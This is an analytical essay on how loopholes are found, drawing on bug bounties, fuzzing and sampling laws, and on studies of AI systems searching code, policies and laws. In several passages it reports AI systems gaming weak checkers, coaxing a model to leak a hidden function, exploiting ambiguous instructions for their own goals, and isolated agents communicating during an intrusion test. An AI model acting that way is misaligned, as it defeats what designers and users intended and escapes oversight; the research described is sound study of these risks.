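When a rule has five kinds of loophole, differences in knowledge within a group hardly help exploiters, who would almost certainly find a loophole anyway. They make designers about 17 times as likely to succeed, though the designers will still probably fail. Diversity is therefore more valuable to designers, who must find every loophole, than to exploiters, who need only one, even though exploiters usually have more of it.

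### What bug bounties reveal

Software companies have tried to match some of the exploiters' diversity by paying outsiders to report bugs. Netscape, which made an early web browser, pioneered these "bug bounties" in 1995, and according to *On the Benefits of Bug Bounty Programs* (2021), Google, Intel, Facebook and Microsoft later ran them. The outsiders search for bugs the same way attackers do, but the company learns what they find before an attacker can use it.

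The programs also produced data on how crowds search. In *Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow?*, Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2017) studied 35 programs on HackerOne, a company that runs bounties for other organizations. The title comes from the programmer Eric Raymond's saying that with enough people looking, every bug will be easy for somebody.

"Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?", a 2017 study of bug bounty programs, found that a researcher's chance of finding another bug in the same program drops quickly with every bug already found. Higher payments can hardly make up for this. If the chance halved after each discovery, the company would have to double the payment each time to keep the expected reward constant, so a bounty that starts at $500 would reach $256,000 for the tenth bug. Researchers therefore have a strong incentive to move to newly launched programs, where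 nobody has found the easy bugs yet.

The crowd as a whole did not slow down in the same way, as the number of bugs found rose in proportion to the number of researchers raised to the power of 1.10. Twice as many researchers found about 2.1 times as many bugs, and ten times as many found about 12.6 times as many. Maillart and colleagues concluded that organizers have good reason to attract the largest crowd they can, because a larger crowd brings more expertise, although each researcher then faces more competition. A company would generally do better to spend money on bringing in new people than on paying the same people to keep looking. This fits Brady and colleagues' observation about new testers.

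An exponent above 1 is surprising because, in the basic model, extra searchers increasingly find bugs that somebody else has already found, so doubling their number should less than double the bugs found. Adding people can produce the extra growth only if they differ from the earlier ones or help one another. Alternatively, larger and buggier products may attract more researchers, in which case the number of bugs partly determines the number of researchers. The figure shows that these crowds had not run out of bugs to find, but it is weak evidence that the next thousand researchers would be more productive than the last thousand.

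The number of participants can also overstate how much effective searching is done if most of them have little skill. Dice's *Bug Bounties*, an article on a technology careers site, reports an argument from an MIT publication that a few elite researchers find the flaws while most of the crowd lacks the ability. If only one participant in 100 has a realistic chance of finding a flaw, a crowd of 10,000 amounts to 100 searchers. A company would still need the large crowd if it couldn't tell in advance which 100 they were.

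Bounty results include only the bugs that defenders found. Nobody knows how many bugs the researchers missed, or how many attackers found and kept to themselves, which is one reason the benefits of bounty programs remain hard to measure. Companies have since expanded their own searches with software that generates test inputs automatically and AI systems that look for flaws before release.

### From code to law

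Maillart and colleagues could count bugs because the companies had confirmed them. A researcher sends in the steps that trigger a flaw, the company repeats them, and the program either fails or doesn't. Most legal loopholes can't be tested this way. In the Schott family's case, the judge partly changed his mind about the warrants within four months, although the warrants and the regulation stayed the same.

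This makes both B and M uncertain. A program's text determines what the program will do on a given machine, so the number of bugs is fixed even if nobody knows it. But a court can open or close a loophole without any change to the statute. If a tax firm finds 20 promising schemes and courts would uphold six, the firm and the government may not learn which six for a decade. More searching produces more candidates but doesn't speed up the rulings.

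The difference often helps designers. A judge with an anti-abuse standard can refuse to allow what the text of a rule permits, whereas an ordinary program carries out whatever its code permits. Legal remedies can also be retroactive. The IRS made BLIPS buyers pay back taxes and penalties, but the army could not undo Paddy's discovery of its informers' names. Anderson's 99% therefore overstates the danger from a single undiscovered loophole in tax law, at least when the authorities are likely to notice its use.

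In other ways, people who design laws are worse off than Brian. He can test Windows before anyone attacks it, and after each fix his colleagues can rerun automated tests to check that old bugs haven't returned. A legislature can't run a statute for 10 million hours before passing it. It could offer bounties for loopholes in a draft, but it would have to decide which reports deserved payment before any court had ruled on them.

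Some rules fall between the two. Anyone with the odds and the prize table could confirm that a Cash WinFall ticket was worth more than $2 in a roll-down week, and Magic players could check Nadu against the rulebook. Anderson's arithmetic should apply fairly well to rules like these, where a calculation can show whether an exploit works, and less well the more an exploit's success depends on a judge's opinion of what is reasonable.

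Anderson's point about incentives applies to both. In a survey of cash machine fraud, he had found that when a customer disputed a withdrawal, American banks had to prove the customer wrong, while in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove the bank wrong. Banks in those three countries grew careless and suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks spent less on security but had much less fraud, because they bore the losses and so had a reason to spend the money well.

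## 2018 to 2026: what more automated search adds

A company that wants more people hunting for bugs has to recruit them, and each newcomer brings different habits. If a program does the hunting, the company can make a hundred times as many attempts by renting a hundred times as many computers, but all the attempts come from the same program. How many more bugs the extra attempts find depends on how quickly new bugs become harder to find and how much the attempts differ.

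### Programs that pass the test and miss the point

Programs were exploiting their designers' rules long before today's language models. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects stories from researchers who breed computer programs. The computer copies a set of candidate programs with random changes, scores each copy with a formula called a fitness function, and makes the next generation from the highest scorers. The researcher who writes the formula is a rule designer, and a candidate that scores well without doing what the researcher wanted has found a loophole.

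In one case, MIT Lincoln Laboratory tested GenProg, which evolves repairs for faulty software, on a buggy sorting program. The tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg's repair made the program always return an empty list, which passed because an empty list has no numbers out of order. In another, from 1997, Robert Feldt evolved control software for braking aircraft as they land on a carrier. His simulator gave better scores to landings that put less force on the plane and the pilot. Some candidates braked so hard that the force exceeded the largest number the simulator could store. The stored value rolled over to zero, and the simulator recorded a perfect landing.

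Feldt expected good solutions to take many generations, but near-perfect scores appeared almost at once. The program's attempts must therefore have hit the exploit often, and it needed little computing to find it. Feldt probably missed the exploit because he was thinking about brakes rather than how his simulator stored numbers. The collection can't show how often this happens, because its organizers asked for surprising stories and printed the best of the 90 they received.

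*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes a much more capable search of the same general kind. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, uses a language model to rewrite promising programs instead of changing them at random. In its usual mode, each program is itself a search method that runs for a fixed time, perhaps 100 seconds, so one slow call to the language model can start a fast search through millions of possible answers. A checker written by the researchers scores the best answer each program finds.

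The team, which included the mathematician Terence Tao, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), it slightly improved on the best known result in 23 of them, matched it in 36 and fell short in the other eight. Gómez-Serrano told the magazine that an expert might have obtained any one of the results in a few months. His team, who were not experts in many of the fields, needed a day or two for each. Georgiev and colleagues thought AlphaEvolve was best at finding the right combination of standard ideas when nobody had yet spent the time to look for it, and probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight. The tax shelter SC2 was also a combination of standard ideas, in its case several ordinary tax rules.

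The researchers also reported a "cheating phenomenon", in which AlphaEvolve exploited their checkers instead of solving the problem. Some problems, for instance, require a function that never drops below zero. A checker can't test infinitely many points, so it might test a thousand and accept a function that dips below zero between them. Tao's blog post on the work, *math discovery at scale*, gives an example from geometry. The task was to find polygons in which every corner has four other corners at the same distance from it, but the first version of the checker accepted distances that were only approximately equal. Four corners crowded into almost the same spot can pass because their distances from any other corner are nearly identical.

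In the most elaborate case, a guessing game, AlphaEvolve had to write a program that identified hidden mathematical functions. The program earned 1,000 units for each correct guess. It paid 1 unit to learn a function's value at a point and 10 to ask a simple question of a cheap language model that had been given the function. The researchers had instructed this model never to reveal the function, but some phrasings led it to repeat the function in its reply, for example while explaining whether 1/(x + 6) was periodic. Soon the highest-scoring programs were those that got it to do this fastest. The researchers then accepted only "yes" or "no" as answers and counted anything else as "yes". That closed the loophole, but the cheap model often answered wrongly, so the resulting program was less reliable than they had hoped.

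A longer search makes weak checkers more dangerous. Suppose each attempt has a 1/100 chance of producing a genuine solution and a 1/10,000 chance of hitting a flaw in the checker. After 100 attempts, the search has a 63% chance of having found a genuine solution and a 1% chance of having hit the flaw. After 50,000 attempts, it has almost certainly done both. If exploiting the flaw scores higher than any genuine solution, the system returns the exploit instead. A checker that worked well in a small trial may therefore fail in a large one.

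### Why each extra attempt finds less

Fuzzers, which feed software huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and record which ones make it crash, are the simplest example of diminishing returns from more search. *Fuzzing: On the Exponential Cost of Vulnerability Discovery* (Böhme and Falk, 2020) reported that doubling the number of machines finds the same flaws in half the time, but that the number of machines must grow exponentially to find steadily more flaws in the same time.

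Both results follow if each tenfold range of hit rates contains about the same number of flaws, as in the 60-bug program, where ten times as much testing removed only about ten more bugs. If ten machines can try 10,000 inputs in an hour, a hundred can try them in six minutes and find the same flaws ten times as fast. If the hundred run for the whole hour, they find only about ten more flaws. Finding another ten within the hour takes a thousand machines, and finding ten more after that takes ten thousand.

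The bug bounty crowds studied by Maillart and colleagues didn't slow down like this, perhaps because each new person had different hit rates. An added machine running the same fuzzer has the same hit rates as the others.

Language models fall in between, because they can vary their answers but draw them all from the same training. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave models the same task up to 10,000 times and counted it as solved if any attempt was correct, which is coverage as defined here. Every attempt used the same prompt, so the answers varied only because models pick their words with some randomness. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of a set of real software problems in one attempt each, 29.6% in five and 56% in 250. The first four extra attempts added 3.4 percentage points each on average, and the next 245 added about 0.1 each.

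Even so, repeated attempts were often good value. Five attempts per problem with the DeepSeek model cost $10.80 for the whole set and solved more problems than one attempt each with GPT-4o, which cost $39. All these models are weak by 2026 standards, so their scores are out of date, but the slowing growth has a general cause.

The hit rate of Gemma-2B, a small Google model, varied greatly across a set of competitive programming problems. It solved 0.02% of them in one attempt each. If every problem had had that hit rate, 10,000 attempts at each would have solved about 86% of them, but they solved 7.1%. A few problems must therefore have had hit rates much higher than the average, and most had much lower ones. The eight models in another family, Pythia, solved none of these problems in 10,000 attempts at each, so their hit rate on any given problem was probably below 3 in 10,000 and may have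 been zero.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explained how this variation produces the slow growth. In Pythia's attempts at 128 mathematics problems, the chance that every attempt at a given problem fails shrank exponentially with the number of attempts, as the basic model predicts. But the average of that chance over all the problems fell much more slowly, following a power law, because a few extremely hard problems dominate the average once Pythia has solved the rest.

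The same derivation works for loopholes. Let f(p) be the density of hit rates, so that f(p) dp is the share of loopholes with hit rates between p and p + dp. The share that k attempts miss is

U(k) = ∫ (1 − p)^k f(p) dp.

When k is large, (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−kp) for small p, and it is nearly zero for any p much bigger than 1/k. Only the density near p = 0 then matters. Suppose that near zero it behaves like C·p^(b−1), where C and b are positive constants. Substituting x = kp gives

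U(k) ≈ C·k^(−b) ∫ x^(b−1) e^(−x) dx = C·Γ(b)·k^(−b).

The last integral, the gamma function Γ(b), doesn't depend on k. The share of loopholes still unfound therefore falls as k^(−b). Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the reverse, under mild conditions. If results follow this power law, the density near zero must have this form. (Their law is for the negative logarithm of coverage, which is almost the same as the share unfound once coverage is high.)

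The exponent b measures how scarce the very hard loopholes are. If b is 0.5, making a hundred times as many attempts cuts the unfound share tenfold, because 100^0.5 = 10. If b is 0.1, it cuts the share only by a factor of about 1.6. A designer who has missed 40% of the loopholes could reduce that to 4% in the first case but only to about 25% in the second. As b approaches zero, the density approaches 1/p, which puts equal numbers of loopholes in each tenfold range of hit rates. The number of loopholes found then grows with the logarithm of the number of attempts, as in Böhme and Falk's result.

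These laws come from software and mathematics problems, and no one knows the right value of b for a tax code, but a designer could estimate it. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted a distribution of hit rates to a limited number of attempts and used it to predict the results of many more. In tests on artificial data with a known exponent, their method needed 100 to 10,000 times less computing than the usual curve fitting for the same accuracy. Someone checking a draft rule could run a thousand attempts, record how often each loophole turns up, and predict what a million attempts would find. Like Nielsen and Landauer's estimate, the prediction would leave out any loophole that this searcher could never find.

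### What this does to the gap

Let N be the number of attempts by exploiters and D the number by designers. If finds grow as a·ln k, where a reflects how many loopholes each range of hit rates contains, exploiters find a·ln N loopholes and designers find a·ln D. The gap between them is

a·ln N − a·ln D = a·ln(N/D).

The gap between the number of loopholes the drivers find and the number the council finds depends only on the ratio of their attempts. On Market Street, the drivers made 10,000 attempts and the council made 20, a ratio of 500. If the rule has ten loopholes in each tenfold range of hit rates, *a* is about 4.3 and the drivers find about 27 more loopholes than the council. If AI lets the drivers make a million attempts while the council still makes 20, the ratio rises to 50,000 and the gap grows to about 47, or 1.7 times its previous size. If both sides make a hundred times as many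 attempts, the gap remains about 27.

The table compares this with the power law. The last two columns are calculated by assuming that the rule has 100 loopholes and that k attempts miss a share k^(−b) of them.

| Who makes 100 times as many attempts | Designers' attempts | Exploiters' attempts | Gap, logarithmic law | Gap, b = 0.1 | Gap, b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 20 | 10,000 | 27 | 34 | 21 |
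| Only exploiters | 20 | 1,000,000 | 47 | 49 | 22 |
| Both | 2,000 | 1,000,000 | 27 | 22 | 2 |
| Only designers | 2,000 | 10,000 | 7 | 7 | 1 |

Equal growth never widens the gap in these examples. When b is 0.5, it nearly closes the gap, because very hard loopholes are scarce and both sides run out of loopholes to find. Exploiters who get AI search first also gain almost nothing at b = 0.5, because they had already found 99 of the 100 loopholes without it. They gain most when there are many obscure loopholes.

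Under the logarithmic law, equal growth changes which loopholes are in the gap but not how many. The 27 loopholes in the gap used to have hit rates from about 1/10,000 to 1/20, while the 27 there now have rates from about 1/1,000,000 to 1/2,000. The car-shuffling trick is no longer among them. But an exploiter needs only one open loophole, so replacing 27 fairly obvious ones with 27 obscure ones may not save the council much money.

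If AI makes attempts cheaper for everybody, the ratio N/D may not change. Under the logarithmic law, the attempt after the kth finds a/k loopholes on average. A searcher who gains V from each loophole and pays c per attempt should stop when a·V/k falls to c, which happens at k = a·V/c. Cutting c by a factor of 100 therefore multiplies both sides' attempts by 100 and leaves N/D unchanged. The ratio then depends on what a loophole is worth to each side. If exploiters gain $500,000 from one, and the officials who set the designers' budget act as if closing one were worth $1,000, exploiters will make 500 times as many attempts, whatever an attempt costs. Cheaper search would raise this ratio only if exploiters got it earlier, paid less for it or made more use of it. Legislators might well be slow to adopt it, because they bear little of the cost of a bad tax rule.

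A better model has much the same effect as more attempts. Brown and colleagues plotted coverage against the logarithm of the number of attempts and found that the curves for models from one family had similar shapes but were shifted sideways. Using a stronger model from the family is therefore like multiplying the number of attempts by a constant. If exploiters had a model with ten times the hit rates of the designers' model, the Market Street ratio would rise from 500 to 5,000, and the gap would grow by ten loopholes.

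### Recognizing a find

In the formulas, a loophole counts as found once any attempt contains it, but somebody still has to pick it out from thousands of failures. For tasks such as formal proofs, a program can check every attempt, so higher coverage means more solved problems. For math word problems, Brown and colleagues tried choosing the most common answer and the answer that a second AI model rated highest. When they increased the attempts from 100 to 10,000, the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the share for which these methods chose a correct answer rose only from 40.5% to 41.4% at best.

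Taking the most common answer is an especially bad way to look for loopholes. If 6,000 of 10,000 attempts produce the idea of moving the car and only one produces the advertising van, a vote will pick moving the car, which the council's officials would already have thought of.

Automatic tests can also give wrong results. Of the software problems that Brown and colleagues used, 11.3% had tests that gave inconsistent results when run repeatedly on the same answer, so an incorrect answer could pass by luck if a model submitted enough of them. More attempts therefore help most where a reliable check is fast and inexpensive. For other rules, they mainly produce more candidate loopholes for a person to read.

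### Copies and near-copies

If every AI searcher has the same blind spots, a million attempts may find far fewer loopholes than the formulas imply. Multiple-choice tests give some idea of how much models' failures overlap. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) tested 37 models on more than 12,000 questions and found 160 that all of them got wrong. If the models' errors were independent, all 37 would miss the same question only about once in 500,000 questions, even if each model were wrong 70% of the time.

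Some questions are hard for everyone, and a few may have had faulty answer keys. But the models also tended to choose the same wrong answer. Each of the 160 questions had nine wrong options. If the models had chosen among these at random, the most popular one would have drawn about 23% of them. Its actual share varied across questions, spread fairly evenly from 23% to 100%.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found similar agreement in much larger sets of models, including one of 349. Models with shared characteristics agreed more, but so did some with no publicly known connection. On one set of questions, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models also had more strongly correlated errors. If this continues, replacing older models with better ones will raise the average hit rate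 but leave less variety among the searchers.

The most recent evidence comes from *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), which tested 15 models on questions about the Colombian legal system. When models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. On 98.4% of the questions, however, at least one model was right.

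The last figure is the relevant one for someone who can check the answers. The best model alone missed 9.5% of the questions, and all 15 missed the same 1.6%, so using all of them cut the misses about sixfold. The gain is real but modest for 15 searchers. If each model had been wrong half the time, independently of the others, all 15 would have failed on only one question in about 33,000. Some of the correct answers may also have been lucky guesses, which a multiple-choice test can't distinguish from knowledge.

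Loophole hunters don't choose from a list of options, and a wrong idea wastes only one attempt. Researchers disagree about whether models come up with the same ideas when nobody supplies a list. Jiang and colleagues argued in *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) that models repeat themselves and resemble one another so closely that they threaten human creativity. In their main example, they asked 25 models, 50 times each, for a metaphor about time. They reported that the answers formed two main clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

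Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the experiment with 15 newer models and a nearly identical prompt. They also found little variety, but the pattern was different. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers, a sculptor in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6% (some answers offered more than one comparison). Ten other comparisons were less common, and 23 rare ones together appeared in 6% of the answers. Time was among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, so it was a favorable example for the original claim.

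For a loophole search, rare ideas matter more than common ones. If a model produces a certain idea once in 750 answers, 3,000 attempts have about a 98% chance of producing it at least once. If the model has only two ideas, more attempts won't produce a third. Schaeffer and colleagues similarly argued that if there were only two clusters, developers would have to change the models to get more variety, but if rare ideas already exist, users can try to bring them out.

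Those totals make the supply of rare ideas look better than it was, however. The rare ideas came largely from five of the 15 models, which often listed several metaphors instead of giving one. Of the 37 comparisons in the data, 26 appeared only in answers with more than one metaphor. Among single-metaphor answers, the variety was equivalent to fewer than two equally common ideas. Asking a model for 20 loopholes at a time might therefore produce ideas that it would hardly ever give as its only answer, though the experiment didn't test this.

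Schaeffer and colleagues also questioned how Jiang and colleagues had measured similarity. The original study treated a similarity score above 0.8 as a sign that two answers had converged. But between 20% and 32% of pairs that answered the same prompt with different ideas also scored above 0.8. Pairs from the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remained after this correction. Neither group asked people for metaphors, and many people would presumably also have compared time to a river.

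### Changing the prompt, the goal or the model

A searcher can try to make attempts more varied without retraining anything. The easiest way is to change the prompt, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that this reliably increased the variety of answers by their measures.

Spreading attempts across prompts could help a lot if a loophole is easy to find from one starting point and impossible to find from others. Suppose the council has 100 possible prompts, and the loophole has a hit rate of 1/100 under one of them and zero under the rest. If the council picks one prompt at random and uses it 10,000 times, it has about a 1% chance of success, because it will probably pick the wrong prompt. If it uses each prompt 100 times, its chance is 63% with the same total number of attempts. When the council has no idea which prompt is best, spreading its attempts never lowers its chance of success compared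 with using a single prompt.

AlphaEvolve's results can depend heavily on the prompt. Georgiev and colleagues asked it for the smallest possible geometric set of a certain kind. Without a hint, it found only sets clearly worse than the best known one. When they told it that a set of the known size existed, but not how to build one, it immediately did better and eventually found several of that size. It also did much better when its users were experts on the problem. An exploiter who has heard that a rival pays no tax on a certain kind of income may have a similar advantage over a designer who doesn't know that a loophole exists.

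For loopholes, the most natural change is to give each searcher a different goal. One prompt can describe a commuter, another a delivery firm and another an advertiser. This would copy some of the variety of goals that makes real exploiters hard to anticipate. But someone has to think of the advertiser first, and a council that never considered advertising might also leave it off the list of goals. A model could write the list, but this would help only to the extent that it included goals the council would have missed. The metaphor experiment doesn't settle this, because a variety score rises even if the new answers are useless.

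Mixing models can help too, even when some are weaker. Georgiev and colleagues compared a powerful language model inside AlphaEvolve with one that cost about a fifteenth as much for input and a thirtieth as much for output. On a fairly simple problem, the cheap model needed about twice as many calls but was still the most economical choice. They also found that runs using only the most expensive models sometimes did worse than runs that occasionally used a cheap one. They suggested that the weaker model's ideas were worse on average but different. On a harder problem, however, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions.

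Similarity between models sometimes helps designers. If both sides use the same model with the same prompts and make the same number of attempts, each has the same chance, q, of finding a given loophole. The chance that exploiters find it and designers miss it is q(1 − q), which is never more than 25%. If only the exploiters' model can find the loophole, that chance is q, which may be close to 100%. A loophole that both sides miss does no harm until someone without the same blind spot finds it.

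### Searchers that share what they find

In the basic model, searchers work separately, but AI agents can also exchange results. Sharing could stop them from repeating one another's failures and let one agent finish what another started. It could also lead them all to pursue the same promising idea, which would make the search less varied.

AlphaEvolve's parallel searches share their best constructions. Georgiev and colleagues varied the number of searches from two to 20 and measured how long the system took to beat the best published result on one problem. With 20, it got there much sooner, but even with sharing it made more calls to the language model in total, which cost more money. The extra speed matters most when exploiters are racing to use a loophole before a designer closes it.

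AI agents can already run in large numbers. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files during the July security test in which agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. If 1,200 agents each tried once an hour to find a loophole in the Market Street rule, they would pass the drivers' 10,000 attempts in less than nine hours. The number of distinct ideas in the agents' attempts would depend on the prompts, the models and what the agents told one another.

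## 2021 to 2026: AI systems search laws and policies for loopholes

In a 2021 Belfer Center essay, Bruce Schneier predicted that AI systems would find loopholes in social, economic and political systems and exploit them at a speed, scale and scope that people could not match. He asked how many new loopholes an AI would find if someone gave it the whole US tax code and told it to minimize tax. He didn't know whether it would be dozens, hundreds or thousands, but he thought the world would probably find out within ten years.

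Schneier used "speed" to mean that a search that takes people months might take a computer hours or seconds. "Scale" meant that a computer could use each discovery many times over. "Scope" meant that AI systems were making more kinds of decisions, such as who gets a loan, so exploiting them would do more damage. In 2021 he could point only to precursors, in which computers applied methods that people had supplied. DoNotPay, an automated service, had helped drivers in cities like London and New York overturn hundreds of thousands of parking tickets, and high-frequency traders used computers to act on opportunities faster than any person could.

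Schneier wrote that an AI would need rules in a form it could process, a goal, and feedback on its performance to find loopholes itself. He therefore expected the first AI-generated loopholes to appear in finance, where many rules are close to formulas. He thought ambiguity would protect most other rules for some time, so tax lawyers would still have work. Sports seemed safer still. Hockey players, for example, discovered that a curved stick gives a faster and more accurate shot, and the rules didn't mention curved sticks. An AI would have to understand players' bodies and the aerodynamics of the puck, as well as the rulebook, to find that loophole.

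Language models have largely removed the first obstacle, because they can read a law as written. Feedback is still hard to get because nobody can run a statute to see whether a scheme works. Researchers have therefore used substitutes, such as flaws that lawyers planted, simulated institutions, and the fixes that real regulators later made.

A model that rediscovers a known loophole can search a rule, but it may only be finding what people have already found. If the loophole is unrecorded, the model may have found something the rule's designers missed. It is much harder to study whether anyone then profits from the loophole.

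### A cheap ticket and an ambiguous request

When Anthropic announced its model Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it included an example from τ²-bench, a test in which an AI acts as a customer-service agent and has to follow a company's written policy. A distressed airline customer wanted to change the flights on a basic economy ticket, the cheapest kind. The policy didn't allow changes to basic economy flights, so the test's designers expected the AI to refuse. Claude found a way to help in three steps:

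1. It noticed that the policy let customers change cabins, even if they had basic economy tickets.
2. It moved the customer to a higher cabin, for which the customer would pay the difference in price.
3. The ticket was then no longer basic economy, so Claude could change the flights.

The test counted this as a failure because its designers hadn't anticipated it. Anthropic considered the solution legitimate, but acknowledged that a clever way around a restriction could count as gaming the rules in other settings.

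Whether the trick was a loophole depends on why the airline bans changes. Suppose basic economy costs $150 and ordinary economy $210, and the airline uses the ban to sell the more expensive ticket to people who might need to change their plans. If 100 such people buy ordinary economy from the start, the airline earns an extra $6,000. If they instead buy basic economy, knowing they can upgrade later, and only ten need to, it earns an extra $600. The trick then defeats the ban's purpose. But if the airline wants only people who change flights to pay the higher fare, the trick does no harm.

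Like the Magic cards Nadu and Shuko, the two provisions cause trouble only when combined. A policy with 40 provisions has 780 pairs, few enough for a patient designer to check. The case is interesting because nobody had asked Claude to find a loophole. It was trying to help a customer, while the designers were thinking about when an agent should refuse. But Anthropic chose the example for an announcement, so it doesn't show how often a model would find such a loophole.

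Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025) tested this kind of behavior more systematically in *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*. They gave models a goal and a user instruction that conflicted with it but could be read in more than one way. For example, a model's goal might be to keep as many of its ten apples as it can, while the user asks for "some" of them. Handing over one apple arguably satisfies the request, though the user probably wanted more. The researchers found that stronger models could identify ambiguities and use them to serve their own goals. The models that did so explicitly reasoned about the ambiguity and the conflict.

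So ambiguity, which Schneier expected to hold AI systems back, also gives them something to exploit. His argument is still partly right, because it is hard to know which reading of an ambiguous tax rule a court will accept. A model can produce ten readings of a clause in seconds, but finding out whether any of them saves tax may take years.

### Flaws that lawyers planted

In *Legal Zero-Days*, Sadler and Sherburn (2025) tested whether models could find serious flaws in legislation. In computer security, a zero-day is a flaw that a software maker doesn't yet know about and so has had no time to fix. They require a legal zero-day to be a new discovery about how one or more laws work, take effect without a lawsuit or an official decision, come from outside the legal system, seriously disrupt government or society, and take weeks or months to repair.

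The paper's main example is from Australia, where the constitution has barred dual citizens from parliament since 1901. In 2017, it emerged that several members were citizens of other countries under those countries' laws. The Deputy Prime Minister lost his seat, the government temporarily lost its majority, and the crisis took about 18 months to resolve. The case doesn't perfectly fit the definition, because the Deputy Prime Minister stayed in office until the High Court ruled against him. It also wasn't a loophole, since nobody was using the constitution's wording to defeat its purpose. But finding such a flaw takes much the same skill as finding a loophole, because both require tracing how separate provisions interact.

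To measure this skill, Sadler and Sherburn asked lawyers to plant flaws in real legislation. The lawyers chose laws they knew well, on subjects like food safety, copyright and citizenship, and looked for clauses that much of the law depended on. They then made small changes that looked reasonable but broke something important. One of these puzzles narrowed a few technical definitions. The new definitions matched the ordinary meanings of the words, but a reader who traced them through the rest of the act would find that it no longer banned some of the conduct it was meant to ban. Each puzzle took a lawyer three to ten hours to write.

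The models saw the original law and the altered version, both shortened to fit, and had to identify the flaw and explain why it mattered. The best of the six models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, succeeded 10% of the time. OpenAI's o3 scored 6.7%, and the lowest score was 1.9%. Sadler and Sherburn expected human experts to do much better, but they reported results only for models.

These scores are too uncertain to rank the models. The margin of error on the top score was 13.5 percentage points, more than the score itself. All six percentages are consistent with a set of nine puzzles, with the best model correct in nine of 90 attempts. If each of those attempts had had the same 10% chance of success, the margin would have been only about six points. The wider margin suggests that the correct answers were concentrated on a few puzzles, in which case repeated attempts would rarely have solved the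 others.

Another AI model graded the answers. It agreed with lawyers on all 25 answers they also graded, but a grader with a 10% error rate would have about a 7% chance of matching them on all 25. Scores were so low that wrongly accepting 2% of incorrect answers could alone account for the lowest one.

The test was easier than a real search in that a model could compare the two versions and concentrate on what had changed. It was harder in that each puzzle had only one correct answer, whereas someone trying to disrupt a government could use any serious flaw in any law. If there were 100 such flaws and a model had an independent 2% chance of finding each one, it would have an 87% chance of finding at least one.

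All six models date from spring 2025, and much more capable ones have appeared since, so the scores are useful mainly as a baseline for newer models.

### SocioHack's 72 rule systems

Liu and colleagues ran a much larger test in June 2026. Their benchmark, SocioHack, has 72 simulated rule systems in three sets. They built 32 of the systems from real rules whose loopholes were later closed, including airline ticket terms, the National Basketball Association's salary cap and a US securities rule on trading by company insiders. They removed the fixes and kept them as an answer key.

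An AI model drafted another 20 systems around planted loopholes, and people checked them. The loopholes fell into ten general types, such as collusion between people whom the rules assume to be independent, or behavior that stops just short of a threshold. The model then rewrote the same 20 systems as stories set in invented worlds, such as a magical academy or an interstellar alliance. This fictional set kept the structure of the rules but left out anything a model might associate with a real institution.

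The main experiment trained an open model called Qwen3-30B-A3B separately on each rule system. In every round:

1. The model read the rules, including any fixes added so far, and a list of what would earn or lose points. It then wrote six plans. Its instructions were to score well, and didn't mention loopholes.
2. A second AI model acted as a simulator. It translated each plan into actions from a hidden list, used hidden instructions to work out what those actions would lead to, and added up the points.
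3. Plans that broke the rules earned no reward. The others earned 0.5, or 1 if they beat the best score so far, plus up to 1 more depending on how they ranked in the group.
4. Training made the model more likely to write plans like those with above-average rewards and less likely to write plans like the rest.
5. If a plan had succeeded by exploiting a loophole, an AI model wrote a fix for it and added the fix to the rules for the next round.

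Suppose two of the six plans break the rules, three obey them without setting a new record, and one sets a record. If the ranking bonuses are evenly spaced, the six rewards are 0, 0, 0.5, 0.83, 1.17 and 2, which average 0.75. The record-breaking plan is 1.25 above the average, so training reinforces it strongly. The two illegal plans are 0.75 below it, so training discourages them. The model therefore learns to look for legal plans that score well, which in a badly designed system will often be loopholes.

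The researchers compared this with three methods that left the model unchanged and used the same number of plans, 60 per system. In plain sampling, the model wrote all the plans without feedback. In repeated prompting, it was given the growing list of fixes, and in evolutionary search, a model combined and altered the best plans so far. The table shows the average share of fixes in the answer key that each method matched with at least one plan.

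| Method | Real rules | Planted loopholes | Fictional versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 53.75% | 44.15% | 60.60% |
| Repeated prompting | 42.81% | 46.46% | 50.92% |
| Evolutionary search | 53.44% | 52.39% | 59.49% |
| Training | 61.25% | 51.95% | 52.10% |

### What training added

Liu and colleagues conclude that training finds loopholes that the other methods miss. The results for the real rules support this, but the advantage is modest. The published percentages are all consistent with an answer key of ten fixes per system, or 320 in total. If the key is that size, training matched 196 fixes and plain sampling matched 172, a difference of less than one fix per system.

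Much of that lead may not come from training. The first strategy the trained model found in each system matched 44% of the fixes on average, compared with 34% for the first strategy from plain sampling. The gap shrank from nearly 11 points to 7.5 by the end. If the first strategies usually came from the first round, when training had hardly begun, something else must explain part of the difference, such as how the researchers selected the strategies to count.

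Plain sampling also showed the diminishing returns seen in other repeated searches. If every fix had had the same 34% chance of matching any given strategy, five strategies would together have matched about 87% of the fixes, but they matched only 46%. The model evidently found some loopholes repeatedly and others hardly ever.

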